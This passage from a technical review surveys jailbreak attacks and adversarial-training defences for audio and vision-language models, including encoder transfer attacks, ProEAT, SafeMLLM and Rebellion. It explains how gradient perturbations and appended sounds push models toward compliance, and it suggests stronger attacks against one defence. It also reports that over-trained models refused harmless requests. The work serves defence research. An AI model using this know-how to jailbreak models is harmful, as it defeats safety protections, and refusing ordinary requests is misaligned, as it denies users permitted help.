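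Discrete tokenizers need an even closer match. A continuous model may tolerate a slight shift in the clean features, but a tokenizer assigns a different code whenever the shift moves a vector across a boundary. If the boundary is at 0.5, a shift from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the token, even though a larger shift from 0.1 to 0.4 does not. Zhang and colleagues found that random noise with the same energy as their attack changed 56% of the codes produced by S3Tokenizer. ROSETok has its own set of codes, so a language model trained on another tokenizer's codes could not use them.

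Some models may also combine a speech encoder with another for music and environmental sounds. Malik and colleagues tested pairs of encoders in LLaVA and found that the weaker one determined the robustness of the pair. Under attack at 8/255, the COCO captioning score was 75.6 with AdvXL-G alone but 10.9 with AdvXL-G and the ordinary CLIP together. An attacker can presumably exploit the weaker encoder in an audio model too, so replacing only the speech encoder with a robust one would leave such a model vulnerable.

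### One encoder as a common point of attack

Reuse also creates a security risk. If many models contain the same public encoder, an attacker can develop perturbations against it once and try them on all of those models, including ones whose other weights are secret.

In image models, whether an attack transfers tends to depend on the encoder. Malik and colleagues computed adversarial images against one LLaVA model and tested them on others with the same language model but different encoders. Images made against the FARE version at 8/255 cut the ordinary CLIP version's COCO score from 126.5 to 44.9, but the AdvXL-H version's score only from 108.4 to 105.3. FARE is a fine-tuned copy of CLIP, whereas AdvXL-H has a separate origin. Images made against the ordinary CLIP version lowered the FARE version's score only from 117.9 to 114.1. Robust fine-tuning can therefore protect a model against attacks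 computed on the public encoder it started from.

Ordinary fine-tuning gives little such protection in speech recognition. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studied recognisers that organisations adapt from public models and keep private. The attacker computes disturbances on the public model and sends them unchanged to the private one. The study measures the effect by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, and can exceed 100%.

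Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper-medium and a version of wav2vec 2.0 on up to 1,000 hours of Polish speech. After 1,000 hours, attacks made on the original models still caused a word error rate of about 82% in the fine-tuned models, only four or five percentage points lower than after 30 hours.

Their defence is a form of adversarial fine-tuning that concentrates on attacks likely to transfer. For each batch, it chooses at random between two kinds of disturbance. One comes entirely from the frozen public model's gradients. The other combines gradients from the public model and the model in training, starting with mostly the public model's and ending with equal shares. The training loss has three terms:

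$$L(f_t(x),y)+\lambda_1 L(f_t(x+\delta),y)+\frac{\lambda_2}{d}\big\|h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $f_t$ is the model in training, $y$ is the correct transcript, $h_t$ and $h_b$ are the internal features of the trained and public models, and $d$ is the number of feature values. The first two terms reward correct transcripts of clean and disturbed speech. The last term pulls the trained model's features for disturbed speech towards the public model's features for clean speech. This resembles FARE's loss, except that the disturbance is chosen to cause transcription errors rather than to move the features as far as possible.

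The table gives word error rates in percent, averaged over four recognisers and three languages. The attacks come from the public models.

| Fine-tuning method | Clean speech | Attacked speech |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4 | 92.6 |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3 | 42.8 |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9 | 27.8 |

The feature term contributed to this result. Without it, the Polish Whisper-medium's error rate under attack was 28.4%, compared with 24.2% for the full method. Nafez and colleagues also found that the public model's clean features worked better as a target than the trained model's own. A swapped-in encoder that stays close to a public one does not necessarily inherit its weaknesses, because two encoders can produce nearly the same features for clean sound and still react very differently to a disturbance. The swap condition restricts only the clean features, so it does not by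 itself make attacks transfer.

TransferBreaker's protection depends on the final weights staying private. Nafez and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the method and uses it to train a substitute model on other data. Attacks computed on that substitute raised the Polish Whisper-medium's error rate to 44.1%. Publishing a robust encoder for general reuse would make attacks even easier, since anyone could compute them on the encoder itself. A developer could fine-tune a private copy to make such attacks less effective, but would then have to train and test each copy separately.

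These error rates do not measure how often a jailbreak would transfer. An attacker can spoil a transcript by moving the features away from the correct words in any of many directions. A jailbreak is more constrained because it has to keep the harmful request intelligible and push a particular backbone towards compliance, so it should be harder to transfer between models with different backbones. An attacker who also has the backbone's weights can attack the model directly, without relying on transfer.

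## Adversarially training only the adapter

Adversarially training only the adapter leaves the encoder as vulnerable as before, so a perturbed recording still shifts the encoder's features. The training can only change how much of that shift the adapter passes on to the backbone.

### Which drift an adapter can remove

Suppose an encoder represents each recording as two numbers. The first represents the speech content, and the backbone refuses a request if this number is 1 and answers it if it is 4. The backbone doesn't need the second number, but the original adapter passes both on unchanged, so an unusually large second number can still disrupt the backbone.

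Adversarial training could turn this adapter into a matrix that drops the second number:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\3.0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W\begin{pmatrix}3.0\\0.1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3.0\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two drifts, (0.1, 3.0) and (3.0, 0.1), have the same length, about 3.0. The adapter removes almost all of the first and almost none of the second. The second drift moves a harmful request from 1 to 4, so the model answers it instead of refusing.

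Making the adapter less sensitive to the first number doesn't help. Halving that number shrinks the drift from 3.0 to 1.5, but it also halves the gap between the request that the backbone should refuse and the one it should answer. A nonlinear adapter, such as a two-layer perceptron, can do a little better. It could map everything below 2.5 to 1 and everything above to 4, which would cancel any drift smaller than 1.5 in the content direction, but not a drift of 3.0. And if a disturbed harmful recording has exactly the same features as a harmless one, any adapter will give the backbone the same input for both.

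A white-box attacker finds the surviving direction automatically because the gradient passes through $W$ and is therefore zero along the second direction. PGD then uses the whole perturbation to move the first number. Whether this succeeds depends on the encoder. If no permitted disturbance can move the first number by more than 0.4, dropping the second number has removed the attacker's only way to succeed. If some disturbance can move it by 3.0, adapter training has only redirected the attack. Only a change to the encoder can reduce how far a permitted disturbance can move the first number.

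### ProEAT's projector loss

ProEAT, a 2025 defence for vision-language models, includes adversarial training of the projector, which is the image counterpart of the audio adapter. A later version goes by the name E²AT. In the notation used for audio, its projector loss is

$$L_{\text{proj}}=\big\|P(E(x+\delta))-P(E(x))\big\|_2^2.$$

The inner attack uses PGD to find a $\delta$ that increases this distance, and the training step then updates $P$ to reduce it. Neither step needs the backbone or a harmful request.

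An adapter that ignores its input also minimises this loss. If $P(h)=c$ for every $h$, the clean and attacked outputs are identical and the loss is zero, but the backbone receives no information about the audio. Training can also reduce the loss by shrinking the adapter's outputs. Scaling them down to a tenth cuts the loss by a factor of 100, but the drift is as large as before relative to the clean output. FARE avoids both problems because its target comes from a frozen copy of the encoder, whereas the target in ProEAT's formula comes from the same projector that is being trained.

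One remedy is to add a loss on clean inputs:

$$L=L_{\text{proj}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{clean}},\qquad L_{\text{clean}}=-\log p(y\mid x,t),$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. Suppose that half the recordings require the answer "yes" and half "no". With a constant adapter, the backbone cannot tell them apart and can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, so its average clean loss is at least $\log 2\approx0.69$. An adapter that passes on the content can bring this loss close to zero.

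The developer could instead use the output of a frozen copy of the original adapter as the target, as FARE does for the encoder. This needs no correct answers, but it discourages the adapter from dropping anything that the original passed on. In the two-number example, the frozen copy's output includes the unused second number, so the loss would penalize an adapter that discards it, even on clean speech. A clean-task loss doesn't add this penalty, so the adapter is freer to filter.

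ProEAT does include a clean-task loss, but in a joint stage that also trains the language model. Each round of that stage has three steps:

1. PGD alters a picture, within a limit of 8/255, to make an affirmative answer to a harmful question more likely.
2. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, finds a text suffix with the same aim.
3. The optimiser updates the projector and the language model together, so that the model refuses the attacked input and still answers ordinary questions correctly.

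The harmful examples are 520 questions from AdvBench, a standard collection, paired with altered ImageNet photographs. ProEAT weights the clean and adversarial losses in proportion to their recent averages. If these are 3 and 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the objective with the higher loss counts for more. Another term compares the losses with those of a reference model to limit how far the model's behaviour shifts.

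### The claim that projector training beats encoder training

The ProEAT paper compares projector training with Robust CLIP, the encoder fine-tuning of Schlarmann and colleagues, in LLaVA-1.5-7B. On the FigStep test, the reported attack success rate (the share of jailbreak attempts that get a harmful answer) was 0.04 with projector training and 0.34 with Robust CLIP. On a test with query-relevant images, the rates were 0.16 and 0.25. The paper concludes that training the projector improves robustness more than training the encoder.

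The comparison is hard to rely on because the paper gives several different results for what appears to be the same LLaVA model. It reports the same accuracy on ordinary questions, 57.7%, for all three rows below.

| Where ProEAT's figures appear | FigStep | Query-relevant images |
|---|---|---|
| Test of perturbation sizes, at 8/255 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Main results for the full method | 0.18 | 0.00 |
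| Comparison of training attacks, PGD with GCG | 0.07 | 0.27 |

The first row matches the figures in the Robust CLIP comparison. Its accuracy also equals the full method's, so the advantage credited to the projector may come partly from training the language model. In the last row, ProEAT does slightly worse than Robust CLIP on query-relevant images (0.27 against 0.25).

A more basic problem with the tests is that their images are not optimised using gradients and contain no hidden perturbation for a robust encoder or projector to remove. FigStep puts the harmful request into the picture as written text. The query-relevant images are AI-generated pictures that contain the harmful keywords, paired with a harmless-looking question. Wang, Liu and colleagues, who developed a prompt-based defence called AdaShield, call such attacks structure-based jailbreaks because they place harmful content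 in the image itself.

Robust CLIP should have little effect on FigStep, since its training keeps the encoder's features close to the originals and those features let the model read the text. The measured rate fell only from 0.36 without a defence to 0.34. VLGuard, a defence that trains on curated safe and unsafe question-answer pairs without adversarial perturbations, brought both rates to 0.00 in the same LLaVA model. A low rate on these tests is therefore poor evidence that a model resists gradient attacks.

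A lower attack success rate may not be evidence of better refusals. Raising ProEAT's training perturbation to 16/255 reduced FigStep's success to 0.00, but accuracy also fell to 52.4%. The ProEAT paper likens the effect to purifying the image with a diffusion model, which regenerates a picture to remove disturbances. One possible explanation is that the model had become worse at reading text in pictures. An audio model could likewise appear safer because it no longer understands the request.

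The nearest audio equivalent of FigStep is a harmful request spoken plainly, and a model that resists such requests may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. *Rebellion* (2025), which studies audio models that reason before they answer, found that standard reasoning training handled plain harmful questions but did not effectively counter audio jailbreaks.

The ranking does not hold in every image model either. In mPLUG-Owl2, whose developers had trained the image encoder together with the rest of the model, adversarial training of the encoder alone cut FigStep's success rate from 0.32 to 0.04, while ProEAT's full method cut it only to 0.14. On query-relevant images, ProEAT did better, with an attack success rate of 0.03 compared with 0.13 for encoder training.

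ProEAT's advantage is much clearer in the overall scores. In LLaVA, the weighted average over five attacks was 0.054 for ProEAT and 0.438 for encoder training, compared with 0.452 for the undefended model. But three of the five attacks are text jailbreaks, which encoder training isn't designed to stop.

An ablation in Bunny, a smaller vision-language model, gives a rough idea of how much projector optimisation contributes. It removes only that step, so it measures what the step adds to the rest of the method, not what it can do alone. After one pass through the training data, the weighted attack success was 0.09 without projector optimisation, compared with 0.266 for the undefended model. Two versions of the full method with different numbers of attack steps reached 0.07 and 0.02, so most of the improvement came without projector optimisation. The exception was the FigStep attack, whose success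 rate fell from 0.42 in the undefended model to only 0.32 without projector optimisation, but to 0.23 and 0.00 in the two full versions.

ProEAT's developers also attacked the finished LLaVA model directly, assuming an attacker who knows the defence. BAP, which alters the picture and the prompt together, succeeded in 68 of 100 attempts on the original model and 2 of 100 on the trained one. For two text attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, successes fell from 98 to 8 and from 100 to 8. BAP is the most relevant of these tests because it optimises the image with gradients. Its result supports training the projector and language model together, but does not show how well a model would resist if only its projector had been trained.

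### Why speech adapters behave differently

LLaVA's projector is a two-layer perceptron that processes each image vector separately, so the number of vectors stays the same. Most speech adapters also have to shorten the sequence, or follow a step that does, and shortening affects which drift remains.

Average pooling is the simplest case. If one feature drifts by +3, −3, +3 and −3 in four neighbouring frames, the drifts average to zero and the attack doesn't reach the backbone. If the feature drifts by +3 in all four frames, the average is still 3, whereas independent random drifts of typical size 3 average out to about 1.5. A white-box attacker can optimise for drifts in the same direction, which pooling doesn't weaken, by running gradients through the pooling step.

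Pooling has no weights, so training cannot change which patterns it cancels. In Audio Flamingo Next, pooling comes before the adapter, so adapter-only training could adjust only the perceptron that follows. A convolutional adapter learns how to combine neighbouring frames, so adversarial training could teach it to suppress rapid changes that attacks exploit, but it might lose speech content too. For example, "pat" and "bat" differ largely in a few tens of milliseconds, or two or three frames at 50 a second, although an encoder with attention may spread that information over more frames.

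Some speech adapters must discard much of the drift in their input, however they are trained. The affine map in the baseline models of *Symbiotic Architecture for Post-Hoc Audio Extension of Frozen Language Models* reduces 8,192 numbers to 1,024, so it removes at least 7,168 independent directions of drift. LLaVA's projector maps 1,024 numbers to 4,096, so it need not remove any.

This lets adversarial training in such a speech model change what the map drops, but it doesn't guarantee safety. If the map keeps 1,024 perpendicular directions at their original length, one eighth of a random drift's squared length survives on average, so a drift of length 1 shrinks to about 0.35, but a drift entirely within the kept directions still has length 1. The attacker needs only one kept direction that pushes the backbone towards compliance and along which they can move the encoder's output.

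The type of compression also affects security, at least for images. In *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Xie and colleagues compared perceptron projectors with compressed ones such as the Q-Former, which uses a small set of learned queries to gather information from many image vectors. The compressed projectors had substantial vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit with very little knowledge of the model's structure. For developers who need shorter sequences, they recommend pooling the output of an uncompressed projector, which they found safer than using a compressed one.

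That is mildly encouraging for speech models that pool or stack neighbouring frames, and a reason for caution with those that use learned queries. However, the study compared projector designs, and adversarial training might narrow the gap between them. The effect of pooling also may not carry over from photographs to sound, because audio frames have an order and neighbouring frames overlap in content.

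A brief search found no audio study that adversarially trains only the adapter. The survey by Feng and colleagues cites the speech jailbreak training of Alexos and colleagues, which does not compare where to apply the training, and SPIRIT, which patches a speech model's internal activations instead of training an adapter. A direct test would train only the adapter in one copy of a speech model and only the encoder in another, then attack both copies using gradients through the whole model. It would also need to check how well each copy transcribes clean speech, because an adapter that loses the content of the request could otherwise appear robust.

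### An adapter belongs to one pair of networks

An adversarially trained adapter is much harder to reuse than a robust encoder, because it converts one encoder's features for one backbone. The two Voxtral models, for example, have adapters of different sizes, so each would need its own training run. The trained adapters take up little storage, though. The smaller one needs about 50 megabytes for its 25 million parameters, at two bytes each. A developer could keep one ordinary encoder on a server and pair it with a separately trained adapter for each backbone.

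Replacing the encoder later could undo the protection, because attacks may move the new encoder's features in directions that the adapter was not trained to discard. The developer would then have to repeat the adversarial training.

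## Adversarial training that reaches the language backbone

Training the backbone changes how the model answers when a disturbance still moves the features it receives. Training the encoder reduces that movement, and training the adapter can filter out part of it. In the inequality $m(x+\delta)\ge m(x)-Kd$, backbone training can raise the refusal margin $m$ or lower the sensitivity $K$, but it can't reduce the drift $d$. With a starting margin of 4, a sensitivity of 2 and a drift of 3, the margin can fall to −2, and a negative margin means the model gives a harmful answer. Raising the starting margin to 7 or halving the sensitivity would keep the final margin at 1 or above.

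Backbone training can also teach a model to refuse spoken requests it used to answer, because the training loss rewards refusals rather than closeness to the original features.

### Teaching a speech model to refuse disturbed requests

Alexos and colleagues ran the most direct test on speech. Their audio encoder is a 24-layer conformer, a network that combines attention with convolution. The adapter has two convolutional blocks that lower the frame rate. The backbone is Google's language model FLAN-T5, with either 0.8 billion or 3 billion parameters.

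They made the base model by training it first to transcribe 960 hours of read English, then to answer 150 hours of synthesised spoken questions. They then trained it adversarially for another 100 epochs (passes through a dataset), as follows.

1. Each batch contains spoken harmful requests. Every request comes with a refusal, $y_{\text{ref}}$, and a generic affirmative opening, $y_{\text{aff}}$, such as "Sure, I can help you with that".
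2. With the weights fixed, the inner attack alters each waveform in 30 steps for the smaller model or 50 for the larger one. Each step moves every sample by 0.001 in the direction that makes $y_{\text{aff}}$ more likely.
3. The optimiser updates the weights so that the model answers the altered recording with $y_{\text{ref}}$.
4. After one epoch of harmful requests, the model spends an epoch on ordinary questions with undisturbed speech and helpful answers, $y_{\text{help}}$.

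The procedure amounts to

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harm}}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta_\theta),\,y_{\text{ref}})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{help}}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\,y_{\text{help}})\big],$$

$$\delta_\theta\approx\arg\min_{\delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y_{\text{aff}}).$$

The plus sign in this objective is shorthand, since training handles the two terms in separate epochs. The objective follows the paper's algorithm rather than its printed equation, which has no refusal term and minimises the loss on the affirmative answer over both the disturbance and the weights. Implementing that equation literally would train the model to comply. The algorithm has a smaller error, because its condition would make every epoch adversarial with the setting that Alexos and colleagues chose, whereas their text describes alternating epochs.

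The attack has no projection, so only the number and size of its steps limit the perturbation. No waveform sample can change by more than 30 × 0.001 = 0.03 for the smaller model or 0.05 for the larger. The paper does not state the waveform's scale, so these limits are hard to interpret. On the common scale from −1 to 1, a single step would add noise with a typical amplitude of 0.001. The reported signal-to-noise ratio of over 50 decibels would then require speech with a typical amplitude above 0.3, which is much louder than most recordings.

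The adversarial stage used LoRA, in which a frozen weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W+sBA.$$

Training updates only the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and $s$ is a fixed scale. At rank 16, which Alexos and colleagues used, the addition to a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has 32,768 trainable numbers, about 3% of the original million. Alexos and colleagues don't say which modules received these additions. They may be in FLAN-T5 alone or in the encoder as well, and the adapter may have stayed frozen. The results therefore show what training against the final answer can do in speech, but not whether updating every part beats updating the backbone alone.

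### Safety under attack

The harmful requests came from four public text collections. Two speech synthesisers read each request in 2 to 26 voices, which produced 6,600 recordings totalling four hours. As a baseline, Alexos and colleagues applied ordinary safety tuning, which pairs the same recordings with refusals but adds no perturbation.

They then attacked every model with 50 steps of size 0.001 on 66 requests held out from training. They reported the safety rates below, and the counts are calculated from those percentages.

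| Backbone | Training | Helpful recordings | Safe responses (of 66) | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | Base | 160,000 | 3 | 4.5% |
| 0.8B | Ordinary safety tuning | 160,000 | 5 | 7.6% |
| 0.8B | Adversarial | 25,000 | 17 | 25.8% |
| 0.8B | Adversarial | 50,000 | 22 | 33.3% |
| 0.8B | Adversarial | 160,000 | 13 | 19.7% |
| 3B | Base | 160,000 | 8 | 12.1% |
| 3B | Ordinary safety tuning | 160,000 | 32 | 48.5% |
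| 3B | Adversarial | 25,000 | 12 | 18.2% |
| 3B | Adversarial | 50,000 | 40 | 60.6% |
| 3B | Adversarial | 160,000 | 47 | 71.2% |

At its best, adversarial training produced 15 more safe responses than ordinary tuning in the larger model and 17 more in the smaller one. The smaller model still answered two thirds of the requests unsafely. Alexos and colleagues suggest that a larger backbone has more capacity to learn from the perturbed examples.

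The advantage over ordinary tuning also held under weaker attacks. With steps of 0.0001, the adversarially trained 3B model had a safety rate of 93.9%, compared with 78.8% for ordinary tuning. At 0.0005, the rates were 77.3% and 60.6%. Safety was still falling at 0.001, the largest step tested, so stronger attacks could push it below the 71.2% measured there. The larger model was trained against attacks with this same step size and number of steps.

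Alexos and colleagues also counted how many steps a successful attack took on average. For the 3B model, the average rose from 8 to 17 with ordinary tuning and to 19 with adversarial training. This average is a poor indicator of how often attacks succeed. Successful attacks on the 3B model trained with 25,000 helpful recordings also took 19 steps on average, yet that model's safety rate was only 18.2%.

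### How much helpful speech to mix in

The larger model became much safer with more helpful data. With 25,000 helpful recordings, adversarial training left it far less safe than ordinary tuning did, but with 160,000 it was far safer. The smaller model did best with 50,000. Alexos and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may overfit on larger helpful sets, and they advise choosing the mix to suit the model's size.

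However, their experiment does not isolate the effect of the amount of data. Each adversarial epoch covers about 6,600 harmful recordings, while a helpful epoch covers the whole helpful set. Going from 25,000 to 160,000 helpful recordings raises the ratio of helpful to harmful examples from about 4 to 1 to about 24 to 1. It also lengthens training, because each helpful epoch has more than six times as many weight updates.

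Dilution could explain the smaller model's decline just as well as overfitting. If the model has little spare capacity, training on 24 helpful examples for every refusal may displace its refusal behavior. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless training data can weaken an audio model's safety even without an attacker. To separate the two explanations, a developer could fix the number of updates and the ratio of helpful examples to refusals, and vary only how many different helpful recordings the model is trained on.

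### What 66 requests and an imperfect judge can support

The 3B model's gain over ordinary tuning is probably real, but the test set is too small to measure it precisely. A rough 95% interval, which treats the two sets of responses as independent samples, runs from 6 to 39 percentage points. Some of the differences between amounts of helpful data could also be chance. The 3B model's improvement from 50,000 to 160,000 recordings is a difference of seven requests, and the smaller model's decline is a difference of nine. The collapse with 25,000 recordings is too large to explain by chance.

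All 66 requests were synthesised, so the test doesn't cover recordings of human speakers. The paper is also unclear whether a held-out request could have appeared in training in another voice. If so, the model may have partly learned to recognise the wording.

A language model judged whether each response was safe. To check it, four people labelled 100 question-response pairs, 25 each. The judge missed 35% of the responses that they called unsafe, so actual safety is probably lower than reported. If the judge always missed 35% of unsafe responses and never labelled a safe response unsafe, the 19 responses that it called unsafe from the best 3B model would correspond to about 29 unsafe ones, and the safety rate would drop from 71.2% to 56%. For ordinary tuning, 34 unsafe responses would become about 52, and the rate would drop from 48.5% to 21%.

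This correction gives an impossible result for the base model. The judge called 58 of that model's responses unsafe, which would correspond to 89 unsafe responses to only 66 requests. So the judge must either miss fewer unsafe responses from some models than from others or raise false alarms, which the paper doesn't report. Alexos and colleagues argue that using one judge for all the models makes the comparison fair, but that holds only if the judge makes similar errors on each model. For instance, it might miss more unsafe responses from a model that starts with a refusal and then gives harmful details than from one that complies openly.

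### Starting the attack at the backbone's input

In the speech experiments, every attack step runs through the encoder, the adapter and the backbone. A developer who wants to train the backbone can shorten this path by perturbing the backbone's input vectors. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeMLLM, a method that does this for vision-language models.

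In each round, SafeMLLM takes four harmful text questions and puts eight free vectors before each question and eight after it, in the same space as the backbone's text embeddings. The first eight stand in for an adversarial image, and the last eight for an adversarial text suffix. The attack adjusts one set of 16 vectors for all four questions over 40 gradient steps. It uses no image, so neither the image encoder nor the adapter has to run.

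The attack minimises

$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\log p(c)-\lambda\log\sigma\big(\log p(c)-\log p(r)\big),\qquad\lambda=0.1,$$

where $c$ is an affirmative opening, $r$ a refusal and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term makes the affirmative opening likely, and the second makes it likelier than the refusal. The training step swaps $c$ and $r$ and updates the weights while the 16 vectors stay fixed.

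Training needs both terms because the second depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the refusal and the affirmative opening. Its value is the same whether these are −10 and −12 or −110 and −112, but with the second pair the model would write neither. When Yin and colleagues left out the first term, the trained model often produced strings of meaningless word fragments.

SafeMLLM trains LoRA weights in the adapter and the language backbone and keeps the image encoder frozen. Its attacks don't reach the adapter, because the free vectors enter after it and the harmful questions are text. Only a separate loss on ordinary questions about images updates the adapter, so the adversarial training is confined to the language backbone.

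Yin and colleagues tested SafeMLLM against ImgJP, a white-box attack that optimises one image on 25 harmful questions, with no limit on the pixel changes, and then pairs that image with 100 other questions. Across six models, the attack's average success rate was 64.0% before SafeMLLM training and 1.5% after it. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate was 75% for the original model, 6% after SafeMLLM and 88% after tuning on VLGuard's curated examples. VLGuard's tuning thus gave that model no protection against ImgJP, but it cut the success rate of VAA, another white-box image attack, from 42.5% to 10%. In the smaller speech model, ordinary safety tuning gave almost no protection against the waveform attack.

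In the image tests, ImgJP has to find one image that works for many questions, whereas in the speech tests Alexos and colleagues computed a new disturbance for every recording. Optimising a separate image for each question would be easier for an attacker, so the very low rates for SafeMLLM may understate how often such an attack would succeed.

In the same study, Yin and colleagues trained only the language model with CAT, an existing method that attacks text embeddings, and then connected it to the original image encoder and adapter. ImgJP's success rate fell to 19.8% on average, but ranged from 4% in LLaVA-1.5-13B to 50% in the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4. A backbone trained without any images can therefore resist some image attacks. A developer could try the same with audio before collecting any harmful speech, though these image results don't guarantee that it would work.

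Optimising the front vectors instead of an actual image also saved time. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a round of attack and weight update took 20.7 seconds with SafeMLLM and 84.4 seconds with the image version. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the 576 vectors that represent an image in LLaVA. After training, ImgJP succeeded at similar rates against the two versions, 6% and 5% respectively. A third version, which disturbed the image and text representations at several layers inside the language model, took 55.7 seconds per round, and ImgJP succeeded 10% of the time.

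As in the speech experiments, ordinary examples were needed to keep the model helpful. Without the training loss on ordinary questions, the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4's helpfulness score dropped from 6.81 to 2.10 out of 10. Models trained this way refused even harmless requests, including one to count the sinks in a bathroom.

### Adapting an embedding attack to speech

Yin and colleagues warn that SafeMLLM may not work against attacks through audio or video. In their setup, the harmful question is clean text surrounded by free vectors. In a spoken request, the words themselves are in the vectors that an attacker disturbs. An audio version would therefore compute the adapted sequence $a=P(E(x))$ and add a disturbance $\eta$ to it:

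$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|\le\rho}L\big(F_\theta(a+\eta,\,t),\,y_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big].$$

With the encoder and adapter frozen, the developer can compute $a$ once, and each attack step then runs only the backbone.

The limit $\rho$ is hard to choose. Every permitted change to the waveform shifts the adapted sequence by some amount:

$$\eta(\delta)=P(E(x+\delta))-P(E(x)).$$

Suppose the largest such shift has length 3. Training with $\rho=1$ leaves many waveform attacks uncovered, while training with $\rho=3$ covers them all if the backbone learns to refuse under every $\eta$ within the limit. But if the adapted sequence of a harmless question is only 2.5 away from that of a harmful one, training with $\rho=3$ also teaches the model to refuse the harmless question.

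A robust encoder would ease this conflict. If it reduced the largest shift from 3 to 1, training with $\rho=1$ would cover every permitted waveform change without reaching the harmless question. This is a reason to combine encoder and backbone training, but none of these experiments tests the combination in speech.

In MiniGPT-4, SafeMLLM's protection improved as the number of free vectors on each side of the question rose from 2, but it got worse at 64. Yin and colleagues suggest that too many free vectors make training harder. A six-second question in Audio Flamingo Next occupies 150 vectors, so an audio version of SafeMLLM might have to disturb only some of them at a time, or limit $\eta$ tightly.

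Another method, SEA, generates synthetic embeddings that imitate harmful inputs, so that developers can train refusals without labelled recordings, according to Feng and colleagues. Developers could also use these embeddings as starting points for an inner attack, but SEA itself only imitates typical harmful inputs and does not search for the worst ones.

### Training a model to reason under noise

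*Rebellion* takes a cheaper route with Qwen2-Audio-7B. It trains the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and to reason about safety even when something has disturbed its internal state. The training data consist of 1,000 examples of safety reasoning and 2,000 ordinary ones, with the questions converted to speech. The objective is

$$\min_w\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;\alpha f_\epsilon(w;D_{\text{safety}})+(1-\alpha)f(w;D_{\text{benign}}),$$

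where $f$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, $\epsilon$ the disturbance and $\alpha=0.5$ the weight on safety. The inner attack takes a single step:

$$\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla f(w;D_{\text{safety}})}{\|\nabla f(w;D_{\text{safety}})\|}.$$

It needs one extra backward pass per update, compared with the 30 or 50 attack steps of Alexos and colleagues.

The paper doesn't make clear what $\epsilon$ perturbs. Its text describes drift in the outputs of the model's layers, which would make $\epsilon$ a perturbation of internal features. But its formula for $\epsilon$ comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, which perturbs the weights to find values where small changes barely raise the loss. The paper also doesn't specify which parts of Qwen2-Audio it trains, so its results can't be attributed to adversarial training in a particular part of the model.

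The main test used AdvWave, a white-box attack that appends a stretch of sound to the request. The sound was optimised to make the model produce an empty reasoning section followed by "Sure". The table shows the percentage of responses classed as harmful.

| Length of added sound | Ordinary reasoning training | *Rebellion* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 26.25 | 1.25 |
| About 6 seconds | 85 | 8.75 |
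| About 9 seconds | 90 | 28.75 |
| 12 seconds | 90 | 32.5 |

The method also reduced the rate of harmful responses to reworded requests from 50.6% to zero. Rewording uses no gradients or added noise, so the training affected more than the model's response to small disturbances.

These gains depended on the size of the disturbance $\epsilon$. The three-second attack produced harmful responses 1.25% of the time with $\rho$ at 1 or 10, but 28.75% of the time with $\rho=100$, which was no better than training without a disturbance. The suggested explanation is that a very large disturbance makes the safety loss too hard to reduce.

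At 12 seconds, 65% of the responses began with "Sure", twice the share that were harmful. In many cases the attack achieved its target, but the model then reasoned about the request again and refused. This recovery is useful, but an attacker who knows about it could build a stronger attack by optimising the sound for a longer target that includes the start of the harmful instructions, or by penalising any return to safety reasoning. *Rebellion* reports no test of such attacks.

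## What each placement does to the backbone's refusals

Adversarial training can remove refusals as well as add them. It may change the backbone weights that produce refusals, or it may change the audio features so that a harmful request no longer triggers the refusals the backbone learned from text. Freezing the backbone prevents only the weight changes.

Let $m_F(a)$ be the refusal margin that backbone $F$ gives to an adapted sequence $a$. If training turns $F$ into $F'$ and $a$ into $a'$, the margin changes by

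$$m_{F'}(a')-m_F(a)=\underbrace{\big[m_{F'}(a')-m_F(a')\big]}_{\text{changed weights}}+\underbrace{\big[m_F(a')-m_F(a)\big]}_{\text{changed features}}.$$

Suppose a request starts with a margin of 4. The new features lower it to 1, and the new weights lower it further to −1, so the model complies. Freezing the backbone would have preserved this refusal. But if the new features alone lower the margin to −1, the model complies even though no backbone weight has changed. A developer can tell the two cases apart by running the old backbone on the new features, which gives the margin after only the features change, $m_F(a')$.

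### How far refusals learned from text carry over to speech

Typing a request and then speaking it to the same model keeps the weights constant, so any difference in refusals comes from the input. Peng and colleagues did this with 246 harmful requests and twelve models in the ICLR 2026 version of JALMBench. They used no jailbreak technique in this test, and a synthesiser read the spoken requests in an American accent. GPT-4o judged the responses, and its verdicts agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 180. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer.

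| Model | Audio input | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous | 9.6 | 58.9 |
| VITA-1.0 | Continuous | 12.6 | 41.5 |
| Freeze-Omni | Continuous, frozen backbone | 9.8 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Discrete tokens | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| Spirit LM | Discrete tokens | 56.1 | 27.2 |
| Average of all twelve | | 17.0 | 21.5 |

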